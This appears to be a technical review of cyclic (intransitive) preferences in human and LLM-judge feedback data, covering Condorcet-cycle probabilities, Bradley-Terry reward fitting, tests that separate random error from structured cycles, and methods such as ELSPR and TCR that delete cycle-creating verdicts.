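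Preference data usually has few raters per prompt and a huge number of possible responses. Sauermann (2022) showed in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* that with three voters and n options, the chance that one option beats every other by majority vote is roughly 2.78/√n, which is 28% for 100 options and 3% for 10,000.

Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for cycles. With at least three labelers and random rankings, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows, because more responses form more triads that could be cyclic. For example, 30 responses can be split into ten separate triads. With three labelers, each triad has a 5.6% chance of being cyclic, so at least one of the ten is cyclic 44% of the time. With 300 responses and 100 separate triads, that probability rises to 99.7%, although the expected share of cyclic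 triads is still 5.6%.

Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to the Luce model, in which each response has a weight and better responses have higher weights. A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then ranks the remaining responses by repeating the process. They conclude that, with high probability, reward models will fail to represent human preferences.

The theorem doesn't support such a broad conclusion. In the Luce model, the chance that a random labeler ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the score. A reward model can therefore fit the whole population perfectly. The cycles appear because a small panel's majorities differ from the population's by chance. For any fixed set of responses with different weights, a large enough panel would almost certainly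 have no cycle.

### Why real annotators don't rank at random

When rankings are random, all responses are in effect equally good, and each majority depends only on who happened to vote. In practice, some responses are clearly better than others, and most raters notice. Tastes are also correlated across similar options. In Sauermann's example of friends choosing a holiday rental, someone who likes the beach will rank most of the beach rentals highly.

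More realistic assumptions make cycles rarer. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* calls the random model "highly unrealistic" and cites simulations by Brandt and Seedig. These gave 15 voters preferences based on a spatial model common in political science. One option beat all the others 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with 50. The paper also cites a review of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that Condorcet's paradox "probably is not a widespread phenomenon". Those studies predate preference data for language models, so they are only indirect evidence about annotators.

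Whether pooling produces a cycle depends more on the kind of disagreement than on the amount. Zhang and colleagues found that verbosity was the most common reason for annotators to disagree, but a disagreement about length alone need not create a cycle. Suppose annotators compare a short, a medium and a long response, and each prefers whichever is closest to their own ideal length. Nobody ranks the medium response last, so anyone who prefers short to medium must also prefer medium to long. If a majority prefers short to medium, that same majority therefore prefers short to long, and long cannot beat short. This rules out a cycle in one direction, and the same argument rules out the other. In the dog example, by contrast, each response comes last for one group.

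Sauermann proved that an overall winner is least likely when voters draw their rankings from a rotating set like Condorcet's. If three voters each draw one of his three rankings at random, there is a 22% chance that they draw three different ones and produce a cycle. That is four times the rate for fully random rankings, and when many voters draw from this set, a cycle is almost certain. The classical 5.6% and 8.8% are therefore neither typical rates nor upper limits for real annotators.

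### One label per pair

So far, every rater has judged every pair. In many preference datasets, each pair gets only one label, and different people label different pairs. Suppose A beats B with probability p, B beats C with probability q, and C beats A with probability r. If a different random rater labels each pair, the share of cyclic triads is

pqr + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r).

For Condorcet's three groups, all three probabilities are 2/3, so the share is 8/27 + 1/27, or one third. If the population is evenly split between two opposite rankings, all three probabilities are 1/2 and the share is one quarter, the same as for raters who flip coins.

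| Population | Majority preferences | Cyclic triads, a different rater for each pair | Cyclic triads, one rater for all three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same ranking | A ranking | 0% | 0% |
| Condorcet's three groups | A cycle | 33% | 0% |
| Two equal groups with opposite rankings | All tied | 25% | 0% |
| Coin flips | All tied | 25% | 25% |

With one label per pair, pooling consistent raters can raise the share of cyclic triads to at most 8 percentage points above what pure noise produces. A few hundred triads would be enough to detect that gap if every prompt were alike. But real datasets mix prompts on which people agree with prompts on which they don't, so different causes can produce the same share of cycles. If 10% of triads are cyclic, the data could contain Condorcet's three groups on 30% of prompts and full agreement on the rest, coin flips on 40% of prompts and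 full agreement on the rest, or one shared ranking with 11% of labels flipped on every prompt.

A dissenting minority can also look like random error. If 80% of raters rank the responses A, B, C and 20% rank them C, B, A, the majority preferences are consistent, but 16% of single-label triads are cyclic. The rate is the same if all raters share one ranking but randomly flip 20% of their labels.

Collecting more labels per pair helps distinguish cycles caused by pooling from cycles caused by random labeling. With Condorcet's three groups, 42% of triads are cyclic when three different raters label each pair and the majority decides, and 50% are cyclic with five raters per pair. If raters choose at random, the figure stays at 25% however many raters vote.

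Another solution is to have each rater judge more than one pair. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on what sparse feedback can reveal. With one comparison per rater, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the kinds of rater in the population and their proportions.

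### How much a reward model loses

Dong and colleagues examine how pooled disagreement worsens a reward model's predictions. They measure the model's excess loss, which is how much worse it predicts the pooled judgments than a model that used the exact win rates.

A reward model first turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then computes a score from that list. Two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss splits exactly into two parts:

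- **Embedding loss** is the information lost when the embedding merges responses that raters treat differently.
- **Agreement cost** is the error that remains because the scores don't match the win rates the embedding can still distinguish. Cycles make some of this error unavoidable.

Three responses in a two-thirds cycle illustrate the split. B loses to A two times in three but beats C two times in three, so if the embedding merges A and C, B's average win rate against the merged pair is 50%. Equal scores fit that rate perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero. But the model can no longer distinguish A from C, and the resulting embedding loss is 0.057 per comparison, in the units of the training loss.

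Now suppose the embedding separates all three responses. The embedding loss is zero, but the best possible scores are still equal because the cycle favours no response over the others. The agreement cost rises to 0.057, which offsets the drop in embedding loss and leaves the total unchanged.

Dong and colleagues tested the tradeoff on synthetic data and three real datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (people's rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (human preferences between chatbot responses). On all of them, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embedding gained dimensions.

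The Jester and Sushi results are good evidence that pooling matters, because one person's ratings or rankings cannot form a cycle. But they don't show that the pooled preferences are cyclic. The experiments on real data measured the agreement cost, not the number of cycles, and win rates can fit the Bradley-Terry model badly without forming a cycle, as the first section showed. In MT-Bench, where people compared responses directly, inconsistency in one person's choices could also contribute.

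The total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, which the paper presents as a reason to avoid the richest embeddings. This argument is less convincing. If a richer embedding keeps every distinction that a simpler one made, the model can still give the responses the same scores, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. Where the measured total did rise, the scores were probably not the best possible ones. In the DPO tests, for example, the researchers kept the language model fixed and averaged its implicit rewards over responses that the embedding merged.

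A further simulation alternated between refitting the reward and shifting the responses towards high scores. The total excess loss rose over ten rounds, so repeated training alone did not reach a good balance.

### Cycles that disappear in averages

Merging responses in an embedding or averaging over prompts in a leaderboard can hide a cycle. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* compared 20 models, which form 1,140 groups of three. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts contained no strict cycles between models when averaged over all instructions and both presentation orders, although its verdicts on some individual instructions were non-transitive. A few cycles between whole models appeared when each comparison instead used a single verdict, with the responses in random order.

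The researchers suggest that cyclic instructions are too rare to affect the averages. Cycles can also cancel out. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A on one prompt, and all three results are reversed on another, the average is a three-way tie. Differences in quality between models are more likely to favor the same model on most prompts, so they remain after averaging and produce a ranking.

Averaging over prompts could also create a cycle, with prompts in the role of Condorcet's voters. Suppose three models rank A, B, C on coding prompts, B, C, A on writing prompts and C, A, B on maths prompts. If there are equally many prompts of each kind, the overall win rates form a cycle even though the ranking on each prompt is consistent. The absence of cycles among the 20 models suggests that their strengths don't vary across prompts in this way, at least in GPT-4-Turbo's judgment. But the rankings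 were still unstable. When the researchers ranked the models by win rate against a single opponent, only 20% kept the same position regardless of which of the 20 models was the opponent.

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also found no cycles between models in a financial benchmark. In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, they had four models classify how firmly Japanese companies committed themselves when answering investors' questions. They scored the models under 45 combinations of instructions, temperature and accuracy metric, and counted each combination as a vote on which model was better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the other three, GPT-5.4 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B, and Gemini beat Qwen.

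This is weak evidence that cycles are rare. Four models form only four groups of three, and even 45 random rankings would produce no cycle at least 65% of the time. The 45 votes were also far from independent, because they were all based on the same 253 test questions, and they measured accuracy against known answers, not anyone's preferences. Chang and colleagues note that cycles may be unlikely in a set with one dominant model and three close rivals.

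Even strong evidence that whole models don't form cycles would not rule out cycles in the data used to train a reward model. A leaderboard needs only one ranking of models across all prompts, but a reward model has to score the responses to each prompt, and the cycles were among those responses before averaging across prompts.

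## Tests that separate random error from structured cycles

A single error can create one cycle or many, so counting cycles does not separate random error from structured cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a judge who compares the numbers 0 to 101 in pairs and prefers the larger number in every pair but one. If the judge prefers 0 over 2, the choices contain one cyclic triad. If the judge instead prefers 0 over 101, they contain 100, because each number in between completes a cycle, even though only one choice still differs from a perfect ranking.

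Repeated judgments are more informative than single ones because they give a win rate for each pair, and different causes of cycles allow different win rates. The simplest test simulates random error and counts the cycles it produces. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the share of cyclic triads in models' film choices against two baselines. The first decides every choice by coin toss, and the second simulates choices from Bradley-Terry scores fitted to each model. If a model produces more cycles than the second baseline, scores with independent error cannot explain them all.

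Formal tests have trouble with close pairs, where most cycles occur. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that when win rates are near 50%, small samples can easily produce majority cycles by chance. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) points out that the theory behind earlier tests assumes no pair is exactly even.

### A limit on changing rankings

The adviser in the first section, who always picked the nearest meeting place, produced a majority cycle although she had a consistent ranking every day. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with a second adviser, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. The majorities form a consistent ranking, but no mixture of daily rankings could produce these percentages. If the second adviser followed a ranking each day, it would place A above B and B above C on at least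 80% of days, so A would beat C at least 80% of the time.

The same limit applies to pooled raters, whose win rates around a loop add up to at most 2. The second adviser's win rates add up to 2.1, which exceeds that limit.

For a 1969 experiment, Tversky selected eight of 18 students because a preliminary test suggested that they were prone to cycles. Each student chose 20 times between each pair of five gambles, and Tversky took the cycles in their majority choices as evidence of intransitive preferences. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the limit to these data, six students exceeded it, but only one did so by more than sampling error could explain. They also reanalysed 107 sets of pooled choices from other studies. Twelve exceeded the limit, four of them significantly, and a 5% significance level would produce about five significant results by chance.

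They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and added two new sets of gambles. Filler choices separated the repeats so that students could not rely on remembering their earlier answers. Two of the 54 sets of results broke the limit significantly, and both came from the same student. Another student produced 55 cyclic triads out of 200, slightly more than coin tosses would produce, but a mixture of rankings could still explain the choices.

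Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences, but real cycles can also stay within the limit. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, with a flip rate of e on every pair. The three win rates add up to 3(1 − e), which exceeds the limit of 2 only if e is below one third. A real cycle with more error than that looks like a mixture of rankings. The reanalysis therefore shows only that transitive preferences could explain Tversky's data.

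Error can also break the limit when there is no real cycle. The 2024 version of *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, a paper by the economists Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, gives the example of a judge who ranks A above B above C but makes mistakes 5% of the time on A against B and on B against C, and 25% of the time on A against C. A then beats B 95% of the time, B beats C 95% of the time, and C beats A 25% of the time. These win rates add up to 2.15, which is over the limit.

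### Response times

The speed of a choice is further evidence of whether it was an error. People choose faster and make fewer mistakes when a choice is easy, so mistakes tend to be slow. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) based a test on this pattern in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*.

Take all of one person's choices between A and B and sort them from fastest to slowest. If A is never behind at any point in the sequence, and is ahead at some point, the method concludes that the person prefers A. In symbols, the condition is

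P(A chosen within time t) ≥ P(B chosen within time t), for every t.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that this conclusion holds for any distribution of errors, as long as the errors average zero and stronger preferences lead to faster choices. If the method detects a preference for every pair in a loop and those preferences form a cycle, it classifies the cycle as genuine.

The 2024 version gives two examples. One participant chose A over B 55% of the time, B over C 80% and C over A 60%. The third pair failed the speed condition, so the cycle was inconclusive. Another participant had win rates of 65%, 90% and 60% around a loop, and all three pairs met the condition. These rates also add up to 2.15, which is above the limit of 2.

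The researchers applied the method to two existing datasets of choices between gambles, one with 60 people and the other with 30. The method could settle every pair in 21% of the possible loops in the first dataset and 54% in the second. Of these settled loops, 19% and 14% were cycles. These headline figures are shares of the settled loops, not of the cycles that people produced. Among cycles in people's majority choices, the method confirmed 19% in the first dataset and 40% in the second. The rest could be genuine or come from error.

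Many of the most common confirmed cycles fit the idea behind Tversky's rule, that people weigh a large difference differently from the small differences that make it up. In one, people twice accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, but when choosing between the first gamble and the last, they preferred the first, which had the larger prize.

Chance may still account for some of the confirmed cycles. The proof assumes that the true win rates and response times are known, but the data contain only 12 or 20 choices per pair in each condition. In the first example above, the method treats 11 choices out of 20 as establishing a preference for A over B.

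If someone tossed a coin for every choice and took a random amount of time over it, one option would meet the speed condition on 45% of pairs with 12 choices each and 35% of pairs with 20, without the smoothing that the researchers apply to response times. A quarter of the triads settled this way would be cycles. The method settled 57% of pairs in the first dataset and 77% in the second, so people were not just tossing coins, though the margin in the first dataset is not large.

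The method would also be hard to use on preference data for AI training. Annotators spend much of their time reading, so response times depend on the length of the text as well as the difficulty of the choice. An LLM judge that answers with a single word has no obvious equivalent of hesitation.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues tested whether random error around a single ranking could explain language models' choices. Their seven open-weight models ranged from OLMo 3 7B to Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model compared 50 items in every possible pair on four tasks:

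- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should hit
- which of two US cities has more people
- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life

The researchers used four versions of the instructions, showed each pair in both orders, and sampled several answers in each condition. They labelled the options with random letters so that a preference for a particular letter would not favour any item.

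The test relies on strong stochastic transitivity. For every three items, ranked A, B, C by their average win rates, the researchers measured how far A's win rate over C fell short of the larger of A's win rate over B and B's win rate over C. They then averaged the shortfalls.

Even a model with a single ranking would show some shortfall, because each win rate comes from a limited number of answers. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts the win rate for a pair from the gap between the two items' average win rates. The curve could take any shape, as long as a larger gap never predicted a lower win rate. They then used the curve to simulate 1,000 datasets. The observed shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly all combinations of model and task.

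Changes in wording or presentation order could have caused this, so the researchers repeated the test separately for each version of the instructions and each order. The shortfall was still larger than expected in all eight conditions for each of the 27 model and task combinations they report. In the median condition, it exceeded the expected value by 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but by only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

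The researchers then fitted a model with up to five sets of scores. For each comparison, it picks one set at random, and then either tosses a coin or follows the Bradley-Terry model. The chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = Σ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ( rₖ(A) − rₖ(B) ) ],

where πₖ is the probability of using the k-th set of scores rₖ, and αₖ is the probability of a coin toss when using that set.

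Some of the inferred rankings have a plausible meaning. Human votes on the moral dilemmas yielded three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women, and the second, with 26%, protects doctors, executives and people who obey the law. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, which resembled the largest human one.

To check that the extra rankings were not just fitting noise, the researchers held out all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the held-out win rates at least as well as a single set of scores. The gains were largest on half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent on jokes and city populations.

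### Does a mixture of rankings explain the cycles?

A test can reject strong stochastic transitivity even when the data contain no cycle. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that the strong condition holds when options differ only in position on a single scale. A majority cycle would also violate the weak condition, which the judge in *JEV versus LLMs* met far more often than the strong one.

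The strong condition also requires the noise to be independent and have the same distribution for every item. Suppose a model always assigns A a value of 2 and B a value of 1, but assigns C a value of −3, 0 or 3 with equal probability. A always beats B, while A and B each beat C two times in three. This violates the strong condition, which requires A to beat C every time. The violation occurs because C's value varies, but the average values and the majorities both still rank the items A, B, C.

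We could also describe the same answers as a mixture of two rankings, one with C last and one with C first. We cannot tell from the win rates which description is right. Similarly, Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

The results on city populations suggest that uncertainty about particular items contributes to inconsistent choices. Which of two cities is larger has a correct answer, so plural values cannot explain the inconsistency. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two of its inferred rankings and forty-first in the dominant one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. If confusion can look like several rankings on a factual task, then several rankings on a moral task are weaker evidence of several value systems.

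A mixture does not account for every case either. The table shows the effective number of rankings for the two factual tasks (1 means a single ranking has all the weight) and the median excess shortfall in percentage points.

| Model | Half-lives: rankings | Half-lives: excess | Cities: rankings | Cities: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
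| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.0 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 3.0 | not reported | 1.1 | 0.02 |

On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B has the largest excess of violations of any model, but the mixture model infers only one ranking for it. Both Gemma models also have one ranking, yet their excess is larger than that of DeepSeek-R1 14B, which has four. Something other than a mixture of rankings must be causing these violations. The mixture model has no term for wording or presentation order, so some of the rankings it infers may reflect those.

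None of the four tasks involves comparing candidate responses to a prompt. The closest is choosing the funnier joke, where the mixture improved prediction little or not at all. The study gives good reason to doubt that independent error around one ranking explains models' choices in general, but much weaker evidence that cycles in AI feedback come from competing values.

### Errors that repeat

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether any mixture of rankings could fit models' choices. The study asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which of two moral violations was worse, such as an act of disloyalty or an act of unfairness. Seven kinds of violation made 21 pairs. Each model judged all 21 pairs at each of six levels of severity, in both presentation orders, which gave 60 sets of choices.

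A mixture of rankings could explain only 13 of the 60 sets. This test allows every possible mixture, including any that Chawla and colleagues' model could produce. They showed that several rankings often predict choices better than one, but did not test whether several rankings are enough to explain the choices.

However, the test has no margin for error, so even a tiny violation counts. Each set also used only one presentation order, and position bias can break the limit on mixtures. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. All five models answered without reasoning, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the models' choices more transitive.

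In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's preferences across all pairs were consistent with a single ranking. If a coin toss decided each preference, this would happen in about one set in 400. The other 24 sets each contained at least one cycle.

These 24 sets count against the view that cycles are mostly random error. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2" as its first word, rather than sampling answers. These probabilities are always the same for the same prompt, so asking again would reproduce the cycles exactly.

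But a cycle that repeats need not reflect a real trade-off. An odd reaction to the wording of one pair can also cause a cycle, and it repeats just as reliably. In a ranking of seven options, reversing any one of 15 of the 21 pairs creates a cycle. If odd reactions reversed a model's choice on just over 3% of pairs, about 40% of sets of seven would contain a cycle, the share that Wasson and colleagues found. Researchers therefore need to change the wording and order as well as repeat the question.

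Averaging over wordings and orders can also hide problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. For three of these four, the average ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. Researchers should therefore test for cycles both before and after averaging.

Random error may still cause most cycles in preference data, especially where each pair has only one human label. None of these studies measures what share of the cycles in judgments of AI responses comes from random error.

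### A design for attributing cycles

To find out what causes the cycles in a feedback dataset, researchers could collect three responses to each of 300 prompts and have 20 annotators each judge all three pairs for every prompt twice, several days apart and with other prompts in between. The data would record who made each judgment and which response came first. The second round would keep the same presentation orders for a random half of the prompts and reverse them for the other half.

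Ten of the annotators would see the original prompt, and the other ten would see a version that states what the user means, such as "Mercury, the planet". Each group of ten would be split into two panels of five, so researchers could check whether a majority cycle in one panel also appears in the other. The test would require 36,000 judgments, less than a third of the number collected for the 40,000 comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference.

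| Source | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Random error | The cycle does not return in the second round, even with the same orders |
| Presentation order | The cycle returns much more often when the orders stay the same than when they reverse |
| Ambiguous prompt | Cycles that return become rarer when the prompt states the user's meaning |
| Pooling | The same majority cycle appears in both panels, but individual annotators have consistent rankings |
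| Trade-offs within one judge | One annotator's cycle returns with the orders reversed and the user's meaning stated |

A cycle can also return by chance, but under the Bradley-Terry model the chance of a three-way cycle in a particular direction is at most one in eight. The log-odds around the loop must add up to zero, so making one step more likely makes another less likely, and the chance of a cycle is highest when all three pairs are even. Position bias does not raise this limit if the second round reverses the order in which each pair is shown, because a bias that helped create the cycle in the first round works against it in the second.

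Suppose 9% of first-round triads are cyclic, as the retest of chatbot users in an earlier section suggested. The 3,000 triads with reversed orders would contain about 270 cycles. If random error caused all of them, no more than about 34 should recur in the same direction. If all 270 were real cycles and annotators had a 10% flip rate, about 197 would recur.

Breaking this limit would rule out Bradley-Terry error, but not every kind of error. The judge described above, who slips 5% of the time on two pairs and 25% on the third, would produce the same cycle 23% of the time. Researchers could check for this by giving close triads more than two rounds and estimating the flip rate on each pair. *JEV versus LLMs* suggests using the extra rounds on close pairs, because swapping the order of the options changed its judge's verdict on 11% of pairs where the chosen option had a probability between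 0.5 and 0.7, but on almost none where it was above 0.85.

Annotators should also be able to declare a tie. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend this because forced choices hide indifference, and someone with no preference may choose almost at random.

The same design works for an LLM judge, with repeated samples in place of repeated rounds. Researchers should reword the judging instructions between samples, because a model with fixed probabilities would otherwise repeat any quirks caused by a particular wording.

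The shares of cycles attributed to different sources will not simply add up to the total, because several causes can act together on near-equal responses, and removing any one of them might prevent the same cycle. Researchers would need to report how much the number of cycles falls when they remove each cause alone and when they remove the causes together.

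## What standard training does with cycles, and methods that delete them

Standard reward model training treats cycles the same way whatever caused them. The best-fitting scores replace each cycle with a compromise based on average win rates. Some researchers think this wastes good data, so they delete the judgments that create cycles before computing scores or rewards. Deletion makes LLM judges more consistent, but the evidence is mixed on whether it improves their accuracy or the models trained on their judgments.

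### How a Bradley-Terry fit settles a cycle

Suppose the data cover every pair of responses equally often and each response can have any score. Training stops changing A's score when

Σ σ( r(A) − r(Z) ) = Σ P(A beats Z),

where both sums run over A's opponents Z. The left side adds up A's predicted win rates and the right side adds up its actual ones. The fit can get every individual win rate wrong, but it must get each response's average right. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank responses by average win rate. Voting theorists call this the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, and *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that the same ranking results when training also penalises large scores.

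In the two-thirds cycle from earlier sections, each response wins half its comparisons on average, so all three get the same score. Reinforcement learning on equal scores leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

Uneven cycles give stranger results. In the earlier family dog example, with groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, the average win rates are 55% for A, 57.5% for B and 37.5% for C.

| Comparison | Raters who agree | Bradley-Terry prediction |
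|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 65% | 48% |
| B beats C | 80% | 63% |
| C beats A | 55% | 38% |

The scores rank B first, A second and C third, which contradicts two of the three majorities. The ranking A, B, C would contradict only one. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes such a fit as pulled toward the best transitive approximation, but "best" refers to how well the scores predict win rates, not how many majorities they get right.

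Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. The scores then rank responses by how many majority contests they win, as Halpern and colleagues explain. In the dog example, each response wins one contest, so all three tie, and the 80% majority counts no more than the 55% one.

The outcome also depends on which responses are in the comparison. Adding a near-copy of C to the even two-thirds cycle gives B another opponent it usually beats and A another it usually loses to. The average win rates become 56% for B, 50% each for C and its copy, and 44% for A, so B now comes first. Halpern and colleagues describe a modified loss that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates.

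Real reward models also share parameters across responses and prompts, so they follow average win rates only approximately. Halpern and colleagues report that a restricted model can even reverse a preference that every annotator shares.

### Repeated training can oscillate

A single fit to a fixed dataset settles on a compromise, but training on fresh samples may never settle. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed training in rounds, where the current model supplies some of the responses for the next round of comparisons. They studied Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO that does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. In each round, a response's new probability is proportional to

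(reference probability) × exp( s × average win rate against the sampled responses ),

where s sets the strength of the update.

Suppose the model mostly answers with A. C beats A, so C has the highest win rate and gains probability. Once C is common, B gains because it beats C, and then A gains because it beats B.

Chen and colleagues prove when this happens for three responses that each beat the next with probability 1/2 + m. If training starts near an even mix of the three, but not exactly at it, the probabilities keep oscillating whenever

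α² + m²s²λ²/3 > 1.

Here λ is the share of sampled responses that come from the current model, and α is how closely the reference follows that model, from 0 (fixed) to 1 (replaced every round). In the two-thirds cycle, m is 1/6. With a fixed reference, sλ has to exceed about 10.4 to cause oscillation. The threshold falls to about 4.5 when α is 0.9, and any positive value causes oscillation when α is 1.

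The theorems also give a condition that guarantees convergence from any starting point. For this cycle with α at 0.9, sλ must be below about 0.7 to meet it. Between 0.7 and 4.5, the model settles if it starts close enough to the even mix, but the theorems don't cover all starting points farther away.

To test this, Chen and colleagues built sets of four responses from the HelpSteer ratings. For each pair, they picked one rating criterion at random and turned the difference in scores into a win rate. This gave 118 cyclic sets. They oscillated more as α or sλ increased, although the amount varied a lot between sets. The random choice of criterion created the cycles, so the count doesn't measure how often raters produce them. The researchers applied the update formula directly and did not train a language model.

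This kind of training can fail even without cycles. When preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, aggressive settings push nearly all the probability onto one response. Weaker updates, a more stable reference and more responses from a fixed source reduce both this problem and the one cycles cause.

### The case for deletion

Suppose a judge compares every pair of four responses and prefers them in the order A, B, C, D, but mistakenly picks D over A. A and B now have two wins each, and C and D have one each. A method based on win rates can no longer distinguish A from B or C from D.

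The wrong verdict, "D beats A", can be identified from the other verdicts because it is the only one in both cyclic triads (A, B, D and A, C, D). Deleting it breaks both cycles and restores the original ranking.

More generally, if there is one true ranking and each verdict is independently right with the same probability, above one half, the ranking that requires the fewest deletions is the most likely to be the true one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues estimate that deletion takes less than a millisecond for groups of up to eight responses, while the judge needs 1 to 10 seconds to compare all the pairs. Asking the judge to repeat every comparison would therefore take far longer than deletion.

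### ELSPR: filtering a judge's training data

Yu and colleagues clean the data used to train LLM judges. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare responses from 14 models to AlpacaEval questions, showing each pair in both orders. Their filter, ELSPR, then processes each question as follows:

1. It finds the strongly connected components, again drawing arrows both ways where the verdict changed with the order.
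2. Within each component, it counts every response's wins. A two-way arrow counts as a win for both.
3. It replaces the component's arrows with a ranking by number of wins, in which equal counts are ties.
4. It keeps only the original labels that match the new ranking.

ELSPR keeps about 80% of the labels. In a cycle of three responses, each response has one win, so the new ranking is a three-way tie. If the judge named a winner in every comparison, none of its labels match the tie, and the filter discards them all. ELSPR also removes the effects of position bias, because when a verdict changed with the order of the responses, the judge's two labels contradict each other and the filter keeps at most one.

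Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on either the full or the filtered labels and tested it on responses from seven other models. The average share of responses in a strongly connected component was 64.3% with the full labels and 50.5% with the filtered ones. The reduction ranged from 10.6 to 15.6 points across five training sets. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average fell from 60.6% to 48.1%.

Having less training data does not explain the improvement. When each judge answered questions from its own training source, the rate averaged 59.9% with all the labels, 60.1% after 20% of them were deleted at random, and 46.7% with ELSPR.

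However, the measure counts two-way arrows, so the filtered judges may be less sensitive to order without producing fewer strict cycles. The benefit was also smaller when judges could declare ties, with the rate falling by 4 to 6 points on four test sets and rising by 3 points on the fifth.

Average agreement with human raters rose only slightly, from 66.5% to 67.1%, with gains of 0 to 1.2 points depending on the training set. The test has about 650 questions, so the average gain of 0.6 points is roughly four questions. The paper reports no repeated runs that would show how much the result varies by chance.

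### Removing verdicts that break the best order

Liu, Zhang and colleagues delete verdicts during reinforcement learning. The model in training writes several responses to a prompt, and a judge compares every pair. Their method, Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), has four steps:

1. Draw an arrow for each verdict, leaving out ties.
2. Put the responses in order. An unbeaten response goes to the front and one that beats nothing goes to the back. If there is neither, the response with the most wins minus losses among those left comes next.
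3. Delete every verdict that contradicts this order.
4. Reward each response with its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

The second step is a shortcut, because finding the order with the fewest deletions takes too long for large groups.

The justification for deleting cycles assumes that they come from random error. Suppose a judge is right with probability p on each comparison, and wrongly prefers a response to one ranked d places above it. Each of the d − 1 responses between them completes a cycle if the judge compares it correctly with both, which has probability p². A correct verdict is part of a cycle only if the judge has made a mistake elsewhere. A wrong verdict that spans most of the ranking is therefore in about p/(1 − p) times as many cycles as a correct one, or four times as many if p is 0.8.

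Liu, Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 8 to 12 responses. On average, 85% of the deleted verdicts were errors, compared with 20% of all verdicts. But the simulated verdicts came from the same noise model, so they cannot show that real judges behave this way. As the previous section described, some cycles return when a model answers the same questions again.

Small groups provide less evidence about which verdict is wrong, and a cycle of three provides none. If p is 0.8, the deleted verdict is an error only 40% of the time. TCR still gives the three responses rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and which one gets the top reward depends on how TCR breaks the tie. A Bradley-Terry fit would give them equal scores. In larger groups, deletion cannot find an error that only swaps two neighbours in the ranking.

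The main test used 1,000 user queries to train Qwen3-14B, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The table shows results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, as the mean and standard deviation of five runs.

| How the researchers computed rewards | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Win rates, with no deletion | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Random deletion | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Reversing suspect verdicts | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
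| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

TCR's lead of 1.3 points over plain win rates is about twice its standard error, which is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance with five runs per method. Its lead over HodgeRank could easily be due to chance.

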